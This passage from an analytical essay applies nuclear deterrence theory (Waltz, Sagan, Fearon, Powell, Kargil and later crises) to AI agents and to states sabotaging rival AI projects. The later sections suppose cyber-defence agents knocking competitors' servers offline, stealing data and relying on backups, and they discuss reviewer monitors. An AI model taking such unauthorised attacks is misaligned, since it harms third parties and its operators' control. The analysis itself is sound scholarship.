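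Powell built formal models of this contest in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990). In them, rational rivals choose between giving way and raising the risk of war. If each knew how much risk the other would tolerate, the less determined side could give way at once. Because they do not know, each has a reason to raise the risk a little more to find out. Suppose every step adds a 3 percent chance of war. After three steps by each side, the chance that war has broken out is 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17 percent, although neither side chose a risk that large in a single step.

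This account makes it harder to separate Waltz's argument from Sagan's. Raising the risk puts pressure on an opponent only if leaders could lose control of events, through a nervous captain, a false alarm or a unit that misses an order. A rational government may therefore want some of the dangers that Sagan blamed on organizations, at least during a crisis. It may also misjudge how large those dangers are, particularly if tight coupling leaves little time to stop a failure.

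### Bargaining between AI systems

Clifton applies Fearon's explanations to advanced AI systems that might bargain with, threaten or fight one another. He gives the least weight to indivisible prizes, citing Powell's example of two countries that trust the same war simulator and could let it decide who gets a territory. For A and B, a 60–40 lottery would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 50 and 30 from a real war. Clifton therefore considers private information and unreliable promises the most plausible causes of conflict between rational agents.

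AI could change both. Clifton expects AI systems to differ from states in how well they can make binding commitments, modify themselves or create successors, and model one another. An AI system that let a rival inspect its inner workings might prove a claim that a government could only assert. If A in the two-year example were such a system, it might be able to alter itself so that it would still hand over the 40 next year.

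The ability to make binding commitments can also cause disaster. Clifton uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each scores 0. If only one swerves, that driver scores −1 and the other scores 1. If neither does, each scores −10. When both drivers choose at random, with odds such that neither could do better by changing strategy, each drives straight on one time in ten, so they crash once in a hundred games. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel first will win, because the other then has to swerve. But if both throw away their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they are certain to crash. AI systems or the people overseeing them might likewise rush to make threats they cannot take back, which Clifton calls a commitment race.

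It is unclear whether openness prevents such a race. A system that can watch its rival may discover the rival's dangerous commitment in time to avoid making one itself. But a commitment works as a threat only if the rival can see it, so openness also makes commitments more useful as threats.

Clifton warns that real systems may follow a messy collection of heuristics instead of behaving like rational agents. Such a system could reject a division that Fearon's A would accept. Fearon's argument is still useful for analyzing it, because the dangers he identifies would remain even if designers corrected every error of reasoning. However, the argument does not predict how often an error-prone system would fight.

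### Small arsenals and simple organizations

Seng argued in "Less is More" (*Security Studies*, 1997) that minor nuclear states have advantages over the superpowers in command and control. A government with ten weapons has few crews to supervise, and its leaders may know the people in charge personally. It can protect its weapons by hiding or moving them, so it has less need for a worldwide warning network or a force ready to launch within minutes.

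Karl made a similar case in *International Security*. He thought Sagan was wrong to expect new nuclear states to copy the superpowers' practices, because many would keep small forces at low readiness. In *Does nuclear proliferation really matter?*, Karl (1996) also compared the predictions of rival theories with the histories of the Soviet–Chinese and Indian–Pakistani rivalries. According to Knopf, Karl thought the pessimists' predictions should easily have held in the Soviet–Chinese border clashes of 1969, yet the clashes did not lead to full-scale war.

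Perrow's theory of accidents gives Seng and Karl some support. A bomb stored in pieces is part of a loosely coupled system, because someone has to fetch and assemble the parts before a mistaken order can do harm. A small force also has fewer parts that can interact unexpectedly than the American airborne alert had.

Sagan accepted much of this when he advised the superpowers to copy the small arsenals and separated components of newer nuclear states. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, he also suggested that the United States share some safety measures with new nuclear states, such as better storage-site security and personnel screening. But he warned that this help could backfire if it convinced them they could safely run large arsenals on high alert. For Sagan, then, the safety of a small force depends on its owner's willingness to keep it small and not ready for immediate use.

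### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver doubted that small arsenals escape the basic problem of nuclear command. A government wants its weapons always to work when it orders their use and never to work otherwise, but these aims conflict. If only the leader can release the weapons, a strike that kills the leader may prevent any retaliation. If crews can fire on their own authority, retaliation is more certain, but someone is also more likely to fire without orders. Knopf uses Feaver's argument to show that even a perfectly rational state cannot eliminate every nuclear danger at once.

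Narang describes the same choice as a balance between positive control, which ensures that weapons work when needed, and negative control, which prevents unwanted use. Under "assertive" command, the weapons stay safe unless the centre releases them. Poorer states can use simple negative controls, such as requiring several people to act together, without the most advanced electronic locks, which themselves only delay unauthorized use.

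To see how the conflict affects a small force, suppose a country has ten weapons. An enemy attack has an 80 percent chance of destroying any one storage site, independently of the others, and each crew able to fire has a 0.1 percent chance per year of doing so without orders. Codes held in the capital would cut that risk to 0.01 percent, but an attack has a 30 percent chance of killing everyone who knows them.

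| Arrangement | Chance of being able to retaliate | Yearly risk of unauthorized launch |
|---|---|---|
| One site, crew can fire | 20% | 0.1% |
| Ten sites, crews can fire | 89% | 1.0% |
| Ten sites, codes held in the capital | 62% | 0.1% |

Dispersing the weapons, which Seng regarded as a strength, makes retaliation much more likely but gives ten crews the ability to start a war. The codes remove most of that extra risk but make retaliation less certain.

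Waltz's reasoning supports the third arrangement. If even a small probability of retaliation deters an attack, 62 percent is enough, and a country can keep the codes in the capital. But governments may not trust deterrence that far, especially in a crisis. Leaders who fear an imminent attack on the capital are likely to care more about the 27-point drop in the probability of retaliation than about one launch in a hundred years. They may then hand out the codes when their crews are most frightened and most likely to believe a false warning.

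Hiding weapons also prevents them from deterring rivals who don't know they exist. Yet, as Knopf points out, a country close to building a bomb has good reason to conceal its progress, because revealing it could invite an attack. According to the historian Avner Cohen, Israel apparently assembled two improvised nuclear weapons shortly before the 1967 war, while Egypt and American intelligence believed that it had none ready. If the Arab armies had done better, they might have provoked nuclear retaliation that they had no reason to expect. The secrecy that protects a small arsenal creates the kind of private information that Fearon identified as a cause of war.

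### Disputes about facts and about theory

Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as whether a government allows its crews to fire without a code, although governments may keep such facts secret. *Rethinking Command and Control* (2015) notes that Feaver had very little data on the command systems of regional powers when he first studied them in 1992. Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, still found little detailed analysis of what shapes these systems. Better evidence could show whether new nuclear states keep their forces as simple as Seng and Karl expected, and whether they loosen control in a crisis.

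Other disagreements are about logic. Archival evidence cannot settle whether Waltz's assumptions allow a rational leader to sacrifice six cities to save another six. Knopf argues that they do, and that people who believe in rational deterrence should therefore expect some risk of nuclear war even without organizational failure.

Knopf also argues that Waltz's and Sagan's theories can be compatible, because states may behave sensibly most of the time, with organizational failures explaining the exceptions. He thinks Sagan and Feaver weakened their case by presenting their ideas as an alternative theory, since a theory about exceptions will look worse when scholars compare theories by counting correct predictions. In a 1997 exchange, Feaver claimed only that the evidence made preventive strikes unlikely but did not rule them out.

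Peter Lavoy, who reviewed the debate in 1995, sided with Waltz on many points but warned policymakers about rare exceptions, as Knopf later did. Lavoy and Feaver could therefore disagree about which theory is better and still give a government much the same advice.

The factual questions may be more useful to a government deciding how worried to be about a new nuclear state. *Rethinking Command and Control* argues that insecurity comes from a state's nuclear posture, not from proliferation itself. If so, ten well-hidden weapons under central control pose a very different danger from ten that frightened crews can fire, even though either arsenal adds one country to the list of nuclear states.

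## Wars, crises and preventive strikes since 1981

Since Waltz published his paper in 1981, India and Pakistan have both tested nuclear weapons and continued to fight each other, and Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear programmes in the Middle East. Critics of Waltz had warned that the Cold War was a poor guide to these regions because, according to Knopf, the rivals there share borders, differ in religion and have fought wars in the recent past.

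### Why nuclear stability can make small wars easier

In the 1960s the political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested that when two states are unlikely to use nuclear weapons against each other, each may feel freer to fight with conventional ones. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox. If Snyder was right, nuclear weapons could prevent large wars while causing more small ones, and each small war would create another chance for the accidents that worried Sagan.

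Suppose that a weak state could seize a strip of land worth 10 to it, but would lose 50 if its stronger neighbour responded with all-out war. Without nuclear weapons, the chance of that response is one in two, so the seizure is worth

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −20,

and the weak state stays at home. Now suppose both states have nuclear weapons. An all-out war might become nuclear, so it would cost the weak state 150 on average. But the neighbour fears that war too, and the chance that it responds this way falls to 5 percent. The seizure is then worth

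0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 150 = 2,

and it pays. If the expected loss were 1,000, the seizure would be worth about −40 and Waltz would be right. The outcome depends on whether the weapons raise the cost of all-out war by more than they reduce the chance of it.

Powell built a fuller model in 2015, and *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) bases its tests on it. In Powell's model, a challenger chooses how much conventional force to use. More force gives it a better chance of winning if the war stays limited, but also makes nuclear war more likely. A weak state that cares more about the dispute than its rival does has the most to gain from nuclear weapons, because they turn a contest of strength into a contest of resolve. Powell thought this described Pakistan's position in Kashmir.

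In Powell's version, the weak state relies on the danger of escalation, while in Snyder's the lack of danger encourages both sides. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) also finds that danger restrains states. In Trager's model, conventional war becomes far less likely when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. The vulnerable arsenals that Sagan criticized might therefore prevent some conventional wars, but any war that did begin would presumably be more likely to turn nuclear.

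### Kargil, 1999

In late 1998, a few months after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers disguised as local militants crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries. They occupied mountain positions up to 12 kilometres inside Indian territory. India discovered them in May 1999 and drove them off peak by peak. It kept its own forces on its side of the line, although crossing it could have made the task easier. Pakistan withdrew in mid-July, after its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, signed an American-drafted agreement in Washington. More than 1,000 soldiers died in the conflict.

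Ganguly (2008), in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia*, argues that Pakistan's nuclear weapons kept India from widening the Kargil war. He reasons indirectly, doubting that concern for world opinion could have restrained an Indian government that had few qualms about using force and faced angry voters and a coming election. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, also considers nuclear deterrence the best explanation for why full-scale war did not break out.

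Kapur (2008) interviewed Indian leaders for *Ten Years of Instability in a Nuclear South Asia*. The army chief, V. P. Malik, told him that India stayed behind the line mainly to win international support, and would have crossed it if the battle had gone badly. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee said, "We never thought atomic weapons would be used". But Malik also said that Pakistan's weapons had led India to rule out a full-scale war. This is close to Waltz's claim about major war, though it does not explain why India stayed behind the line.

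Kapur thinks nuclear weapons also helped cause the war, because they protected Pakistan from all-out retaliation and drew foreign attention to Kashmir. Ganguly and his co-author Devin Hagerty concede that without them Pakistan probably would not have attempted the operation. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* disputes even this. Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that the available evidence can settle such disagreements, because they depend on leaders' motives.

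The origins of the operation fit Sagan's theory better than Waltz's. Benazir Bhutto, a civilian prime minister, told Kapur that the army had brought her a similar plan in 1989 and again in 1996. She rejected it because Pakistan lacked the political and diplomatic means to turn a military success into a lasting gain. Sagan had said that officers neglect this kind of problem. The army went ahead in 1998, and how much Sharif knew beforehand is still disputed. Ganguly reports that Timothy Hoyt, who also studied Pakistan's military, thought it guarded its nuclear weapons sensibly but suffered from "strategic myopia" about its stronger neighbour.

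### The standoff of 2001–02

On 13 December 2001, militants attacked the Indian parliament while it was in session. India blamed two groups backed by Pakistan and mobilized 500,000 troops. Pakistan mobilized too, and soon about a million soldiers faced each other. India planned to strike training camps and seize territory in Pakistani Kashmir, but held off in January 2002 after Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, banned both groups and promised to stop terrorists from using Pakistani territory.

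In May, terrorists killed 32 people at an Indian army camp, most of them women and children. India then planned to send three strike corps into Pakistan's Thar Desert. In June, Musharraf promised an American official that he would end infiltration permanently, and in October India began withdrawing its forces without attacking.

Ganguly considers nuclear weapons critical to this outcome. Kapur attributes it mainly to India's belief that its threats had worked. He also cites India's loss of surprise in January and, by the summer, its reluctance to anger the United States, which needed Pakistan for its war in Afghanistan. But he grants that nuclear weapons limited the plan for the second attack. A former vice chief of the Indian army told him that India could have cut Pakistan in two, but that Pakistan would have responded with nuclear weapons. The generals therefore planned to damage Pakistan's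 forces rather than conquer the country.

This is good evidence for Waltz's view that states avoid threatening a nuclear rival's survival, but weaker evidence that they avoid fighting one. After the standoff, India began to develop a more aggressive conventional doctrine, which Kapur feared would make a future war escalate faster. Waltz had hoped nuclear weapons would spare such rivals a conventional arms race, but Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, which formally models wars that may turn nuclear by accident, finds that deterrence may require larger conventional forces.

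### Air strikes in 2019 and four days in May 2025

In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. India replied by bombing what it called a militant camp near Balakot, well inside undisputed Pakistani territory. The next day Pakistani aircraft struck back across the Line of Control, shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot. Pakistan returned him two days later, and the fighting stopped. During the air battle, an Indian air-defence crew mistook one of its own helicopters for an enemy and shot it down, killing everyone aboard.

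The fighting in 2025 was heavier. After gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian Kashmir in April, India fired missiles at nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani Kashmir on 7 May. The two countries fought with aircraft, drones and missiles over four days, and each attacked the other's air bases. They agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May. President Trump took credit for it, while India said the two armies had arranged it directly.

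Waltz died before either crisis, but those who share his view can point out that both ended within days and neither side tried to conquer territory. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Sood (2026) writes that deterrence has "undoubtedly" helped prevent a full-scale war since 1998. He adds that India raised the intensity of its response in the crises from 2016 to 2025. In 1999 it would not cross the Line of Control, in 2019 it bombed Pakistan proper, and in 2025 it hit air bases there.

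One of those bases, Nur Khan, is close to the headquarters of the staff that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Kapur had warned in 2008 that Pakistan might treat rapid Indian gains as a threat to its existence, especially if they endangered its nuclear command and control. That did not happen in 2025. But each crisis that ends safely may persuade both governments that further escalation is safe too, much as organizations keep a risky routine because it has not yet failed. During those four days, a stray missile like India's in 2022 could also have been mistaken for an attack.

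### Strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 and, in September 2007, a reactor that Syria was building. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and killing its military commanders and nuclear scientists. American bombers attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June.

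These attacks are evidence against Waltz's view that preventive war is too difficult to be tempting, even when the rival has no bomb. Governments have now attacked three countries that had no bomb, and two of them, Iraq and Syria, did not retaliate directly.

Waltz could reply that he doubted whether preventive strikes would work more than whether states would attempt them. He had thought the Osirak raid would make Arab states more determined and more secretive, and Iraq did go on to run a larger, hidden weapons programme until the 1991 Gulf War. Syria fits his argument less well, because it never rebuilt its reactor. After the June strikes on Iran, inspectors could not verify what had happened to more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

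The attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran do not test Waltz's claim that the possibility of a few bombs is enough to prevent such a strike, because none of these states had a bomb. No government has yet launched a preventive war to destroy another state's finished nuclear arsenal. Waltz's theory thus fits the record well once a state has the bomb, but less well while the state is building it. This is a problem for his advice, because a state has to go through that more dangerous period to get the bomb.

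These events are also hard to explain with Sagan's theory, because elected politicians ordered all of the strikes. In 1981 Prime Minister Menachem Begin overrode the heads of military intelligence and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, although the chief of the general staff supported him. Around 2010, when Benjamin Netanyahu wanted to prepare an attack on Iran, Israel's military and intelligence chiefs resisted most prominently. They worried about what would follow an attack, a concern Sagan expected officers to leave to politicians.

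Sagan claimed only that officers are more inclined than civilians to favour preventive war, not that civilians always refuse it. Israel is also an unusual test, since most of its politicians have served in the army and many of its officers later enter politics. Still, these cases suggest that civilian control is a weaker safeguard than his American examples implied, because it restrains a government only if the civilians are more cautious than the officers.

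### Waltz on Iran

In *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb*, Waltz (2012) concluded that an Iranian bomb would probably be the best outcome for the Middle East. He blamed the region's instability on Israel's nuclear monopoly. Each time Israel bombed a potential rival, it kept its lead for a while but gave its enemies another reason to want a deterrent.

In the same article, Waltz wrote that it would be risky for Iran to stop just short of a bomb but keep the ability to build one quickly. He thought a "virtual" weapon would frighten Israel less than a real one, so Israel would probably go on attacking the programme by sabotage and assassination. This prediction has held up well. In 2025 Iran could enrich uranium close to weapons grade but had no weapon, and Israel went beyond sabotage and bombed its nuclear sites.

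Waltz's account of South Asia has held up less well. In 2012, thirteen years after India and Pakistan fought at Kargil, he wrote that both had become more cautious since going nuclear and had "kept the peace". The claim is defensible only if "peace" means the absence of full-scale war, and he came close to saying so later that year. In *Iran and the Bomb* (Kahl and Waltz 2012), Colin Kahl argued that a nuclear Iran would support more terrorism and might end up in a nuclear exchange. Waltz answered that deterrence was worth having even if it meant more low-level conflict.

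In *A nuclear Iran*, his 2007 debate with Sagan, Waltz offered others a hypothesis to test. He said that no country with nuclear weapons would suffer a military attack that threatened its "manifestly vital interests", and claimed that this had been true without exception for more than fifty years. Since then, Iran has fired ballistic missiles at Israel, and Ukraine has seized part of Russia's Kursk region and destroyed some of the bombers that Russia uses for nuclear missions. Waltz could say that none of these attacks endangered the survival of Israel or Russia. But if an interest counts as vital only when no attacker has yet dared to threaten it, no event could prove him wrong.

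### What the statistics find

Other scholars have tried to replace such arguments about single cases with statistical comparisons. In 2009 Robert Rauchhaus compared pairs of states across the international system, year by year. He estimated that when both states had nuclear weapons, they were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war but more likely to take risks in smaller disputes, as the stability–instability paradox predicts.

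By that number, if a hostile pair of states had a 1 percent chance of war each year without nuclear weapons, it would have a one in 270 million chance with them. If all of today's 36 nuclear pairs were that hostile, the world could expect one war between them every 7.5 million years, but India and Pakistan fought one within about a year of their nuclear tests.

Bell and Miller (2013) traced the figure to a computational error when they tried to reproduce the study. Their own analysis, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), accounted for each pair's earlier conflicts. They found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely than other pairs to fight wars, nor more or less likely to clash at low levels. When only one of the two states had nuclear weapons, low-level conflict was more common but war was not. Bell and Miller think new nuclear states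 widen their interests and so quarrel with countries they had not fought before.

*Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, a 2023 reanalysis, attributes this last result to including every pair of states in the world and treating them all as comparable. With other methods, the emboldening effect was less reliable, while a deterrent effect was robust. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, think earlier studies missed part of the fighting because they left out indirect conflict. When they added a measure of indirect conflict, they found that nuclear pairs were significantly more likely to engage in it.

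Michael Horowitz, also writing in 2009, found that states' behavior in disputes changes the longer they have nuclear weapons, and that new nuclear states are more dangerous than experienced ones. This partly supports Waltz, who expected new nuclear states to learn caution, but it also supports those who worry about the years before they learn it.

### Too few pairs, and not chosen at random

These results conflict partly because so few pairs of nuclear states have ever existed. Bailo and Goldsmith scored the conflict between every pair of states from 1954 to 2010 on a scale from 0 to 7, counting one year of one pair as a "pair-year":

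| Nuclear states in the pair | Pairs | Pair-years | Average conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Two | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

Most pairs of countries without nuclear weapons are like Tanzania and Turkey, which have nothing to fight about, and this helps make nuclear pairs look 25 times as violent. Of the 44 nuclear pairs, 25 had no recorded conflict. Multiplying each pair's average by its number of years shows that India and Pakistan alone produced about a quarter of the total for nuclear pairs. The five most violent pairs produced about 85 percent, so the results of a study of nuclear pairs depend largely on five rivalries.

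States that feel threatened are more likely to want nuclear weapons, so nuclear states would fight more than others even if the weapons had no effect on conflict. A fair test would compare India and Pakistan with the same two countries without nuclear weapons, but that comparison is impossible.

Bailo and Goldsmith used a method called synthetic control to estimate how much conflict India and Pakistan would have had without nuclear weapons. They built a weighted average of other rivalries that best matched the Indian–Pakistani record before 1990, the year from which they count Pakistan as a nuclear state. Egypt and Israel made up 57 percent of the average, Greece and Turkey 32 percent, and two Latin American pairs the rest. After 1990, conflict between India and Pakistan rose well above this estimate, as the stability–instability paradox predicts. The same test found no such rise for China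 and India, or for North Korea and the United States, although the second comparison had only four years of data after North Korea's first test.

Even the one positive result provides little evidence about Waltz's main claim. The scale gives every war with at least 1,000 deaths the same top score for fatalities, so Kargil counts as much as the far deadlier war of 1971. The result can show that India and Pakistan clashed more often after 1990, but not whether nuclear weapons kept their wars small.

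The choice of period also matters. India and Pakistan fought three wars in their first 25 years of independence. At that rate they would have fought about 3.4 in the 28 years since their nuclear tests, but they have fought one, Kargil. If wars came at random at the old rate, there would still be about a 15 percent chance of one or none, so luck is a possible explanation. The nuclear period looks worse when compared with the 26 years before the tests, when they fought no wars. Ganguly begins with the early wars and Kapur stresses the long quiet before Kargil, which helps explain why they read the same history so differently. Knopf doubts that the record alone could settle the debate unless there were several nuclear wars.

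### Today's nuclear states

In 2022 Sagan and Vipin Narang edited *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, a collection of essays on deterrence among the newer nuclear states. Its contributors mostly share Sagan's pessimism, but organizational routine is only one of their reasons. They argue that better sensors and more accurate missiles make small arsenals easier to find and destroy, and that rumours and false reports now reach leaders within minutes. Some rivalries involve three nuclear powers, so a weapon India builds against China also alarms Pakistan. Some nuclear states have dictators whose subordinates are afraid to give them bad news.

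Better sensors and missiles challenge Waltz's view that a few warheads are easy to protect. Dictators pose a problem beyond the weak civilian control that worried Sagan, because a dictator may control the army completely and still act on false information. Waltz argued in 2012 that even leaders as hostile as Iran's want to survive. Most dictators probably do, but that does not deter one who has been told that an attack will succeed.

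Nuclear powers may also disagree about what deterrence is. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, describes a Russian tradition that relies on coercive threats, deliberate ambiguity and early escalation, whereas Western writers tend to emphasize restraint. Russia made veiled nuclear threats when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In Waltz's theory, a threat's effect depends on how the other side estimates the danger, which is hard to do when the two sides disagree about which actions are warnings and which are preparations for war.

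## The case that deterrence works between AI agents

Waltz's theory requires only that decision-makers be sensitive to the harm their actions could bring on them, which makes it easier to extend to AI agents than a theory that assumes full rationality. He never wrote about software, so this extension is inferred from his theory. The nearest published argument, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, concerns states that threaten one another's AI projects.

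### How the argument would run

The shipping company described earlier has agents that guard its network. One of them could knock a competitor's server offline. This would make the company's network quieter, but the competitor's agents might strike back and stop the company from loading its ships.

A defender of Waltz could expect the agent to hold back. Its developers can train it to weigh consequences, and the company can instruct it to avoid anything that might halt trading. No government can train or instruct a foreign ruler in this way. The agent can also read the records of thousands of earlier attacks before it acts, while a minister in a crisis has a short briefing. It has no career to protect and no attachment to a favourite weapon. Clifton raised the possibility that two agents might inspect each other's code and so verify promises that states have to take on trust.

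Critics of AI deterrence use a standard of rationality no higher than this one. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. One is that the deterred party responds to costs and benefits, which does not require perfect rationality. The other six concern the threat. The deterrer needs a red line that the other side cannot get around and that it can monitor and communicate clearly. The deterrer must also be believably able and willing to respond, and the damage must outweigh the gain. An agent could therefore be as sensitive to costs as Waltz wished and still attack, because nobody has credibly threatened it with damage that outweighs the gain.

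### Do models weigh costs consistently?

Threats can deter an agent only if it ranks outcomes in a fairly stable way. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models do, by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes described in text. They fitted a single scale of values to each model's answers and checked how well it accounted for the choices. Larger models were more consistent and less likely, for instance, to prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A. They also rated gambles closer to the average value of the possible results, weighted by probability, and the threshold formula assumes that an attacker judges a risky attack in this way.

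This is encouraging for Waltz's side, but a model could rank outcomes consistently without being cautious. For example, it could put finishing its task above keeping the network running. The test also recorded the choices models stated when given pairs of options, and an agent halfway through a long job isn't given its options in pairs.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, comes closer to that situation. They gave models the same tasks repeatedly and separated systematic errors, which recur on every run, from erratic ones, which differ from run to run. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the erratic share of their errors. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several of them larger models were more erratic.

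These findings are compatible, since a model may choose consistently between two short descriptions and still lose track of what it is doing during a long task. The second finding matters more for deterrence. As the threshold formula showed, a very large loss can deter even an attacker that badly underestimates the chance of retaliation. But it does not protect against an agent that estimates the danger correctly and then attacks anyway because of a mistake partway through a long sequence of steps.

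Small slips add up because agents make so many decisions. Suppose an agent attacks by mistake once in 10,000 decisions. Over 10,000 decisions, the chance of at least one such attack is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63.

A head of government may face a comparable decision a few times in a career. If a second system reviewed each attack and stopped 99 percent of the mistaken ones, the chance of a mistaken attack would fall to about 1 percent. A reviewer is most useful against erratic errors, because it is unlikely to slip at the same moment. It is much less useful against a systematic error if it runs on the same model, since it will probably make the same mistake. Testing is better suited to systematic errors, which engineers can find by repeating the test, but it may never reveal a slip that happens once in 10,000 tries.

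Better estimates of loss would also help agents more than they would help nuclear states. Everyone can see that a nuclear war would be a disaster. But an agent that damages a competitor's server risks a moderate loss, and in the earlier table, a wrong estimate led to an attack when the loss was moderate.

Accurate estimates can also remove a reason for restraint. Waltz thought states hold back partly because they cannot know how much damage they will suffer. Suppose the loss is 10, so deterrence needs a retaliation probability above 9 percent, and the true probability is 2 percent. A nervous human who guesses 20 percent would leave the competitor alone, while an agent that correctly calculates 2 percent would attack.

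### What an agent has to lose

Waltz wrote that rulers want to keep a country they can rule. A ruler has only one life and one country, but an operator can copy an agent's files to another machine and restart it after an attack. MIRI makes a similar point about state projects, whose developers can go back to the last good version of a model if sabotage ruins its training. Applying the point to agents is a reconstruction, but the formula shows how much it could matter.

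Deterrence holds once the probability of retaliation exceeds *G* / (*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain and *L* the loss. Suppose the gain is 1, and the loss is 100 if the agent is destroyed for good, or 2 in lost work if it is restored from a backup.

| Chance that a backup survives | Average loss from retaliation | Probability of retaliation needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1% |
| 90% | 11.8 | 8% |
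| 99% | 3.0 | 25% |
| 100% | 2 | 33% |

A reliable backup therefore moves the agent from the position of a nuclear state to that of a country facing a painful conventional defeat. Waltz thought leaders in that second position often gamble. The table also applies only if retaliation wipes out the gain. If the agent has stolen data and stored them elsewhere, it keeps the gain, and with a perfect backup the threshold rises to 50 percent. Even certain retaliation will not deter the agent if restoring it costs less than the stolen data are worth.

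To deter such an agent, a victim has to threaten something that no backup can restore. Idle ships cost money even if every file returns by morning, and customers may not forgive the delay. But the company bears those losses, and the agent will consider them only if its training or instructions make it do so. If the company scores the agent on how many intrusions it stops, the agent may treat a day without trading as irrelevant. The competitor can therefore deter the company, but has to rely on the company to restrain its agent.

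Backups also help the victim, because an agent that survives an attack can retaliate. Suppose backups raise the chance that the victim retaliates from 5 percent to 60 percent. If both sides have backups that survive 90 percent of attacks, an 8 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter the attacker, so deterrence holds by a wide margin. It fails only when retaliation does the attacker almost no harm. If the attacker loses only 0.5 when it has to be restored, and runs no risk of permanent loss, the threshold rises to 67 percent. The attack then goes ahead, because the chance of retaliation is only 60 percent.

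### Whether the victim can strike back

There is a good case that nuclear states' second-strike capability will survive advanced AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays on competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. In one essay, James Fearon, whose account of war as failed bargaining appeared above, argues that AGI will not enable one nuclear power to disarm another reliably. The task is too complex, nobody can test the attack in real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, vary its routines at random or disconnect systems from the network.

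An agent's defenders could copy several of these methods, for example by keeping a backup offline or running the agent at locations that change unpredictably. Fearon's point about testing transfers less well. No air force could practise on an exact copy of the enemy's missile submarines, but an attacker that knows which commercial model its rival uses can often buy access to the same model and rehearse the attack thousands of times.

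Another contributor to the volume, Karl Mueller, warns that belief matters as much as capability. Even if a disarming strike is impossible, a state that fears its rival will soon be able to carry one out may attack first. This motive for preventive war can arise even when both rivals care about the losses they would suffer in a war.

To retaliate, a victim that survives an attack must also know who was responsible. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communication patterns. They ask whom a government would punish after an attack by an autonomous swarm with no clear operator. Nuclear planners had less trouble with this because they could usually tell where a missile came from.

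The probability of retaliation is thus a product of several others. If the victim's system survives 80 percent of attacks, identifies the attacker in half of those cases and then responds half of the time, retaliation follows in

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2,

or 20 percent of cases. That is ample when the attacker could lose a hundred times its gain. It is too little against an attacker with a nearly perfect backup. An engineer who doubles the rate of identification doubles the whole product, so better records of who did what may strengthen deterrence more than stronger counter-attacks would.

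### States that threaten each other's AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known application of nuclear deterrence to AI. It describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The actors are states, chiefly the United States and China, competing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

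If a state races ahead in AI, other states have reason to stop it, because it may dominate them if it keeps control of its AI and will endanger everyone if it loses control. They could start by secretly sabotaging a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. This escalation ladder gives the racing state a chance to stop at each rung. Because each state expects such a response, the argument goes, none tries to race ahead.

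Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that sabotage is feasible. The data centres that train leading models are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a determined state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

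This differs sharply from Waltz's world, where peace depended on weapons that could survive an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the RAND research institute, says that MAIM inverts Cold War logic, which relied on secure second strikes rather than a standing threat to strike first. In nuclear deterrence, the cities were vulnerable while the missiles were safe. A leading AI project is in the position of both, because it is what its owner can't bear to lose and also the source of the owner's future power.

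MAIM does not fit Waltz's definition of deterrence as a threat of punishment either. The lower rungs of its escalation ladder involve sabotaging a rival's AI project so that it fails, which is closer to what Waltz called defence. Only the highest rungs, which threaten other things the rival values, involve punishment.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises a fundamental objection to the proposal. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote it, a state loses essentially as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, since it loses the programme either way. The threat of sabotage therefore gives a rival little reason to comply.

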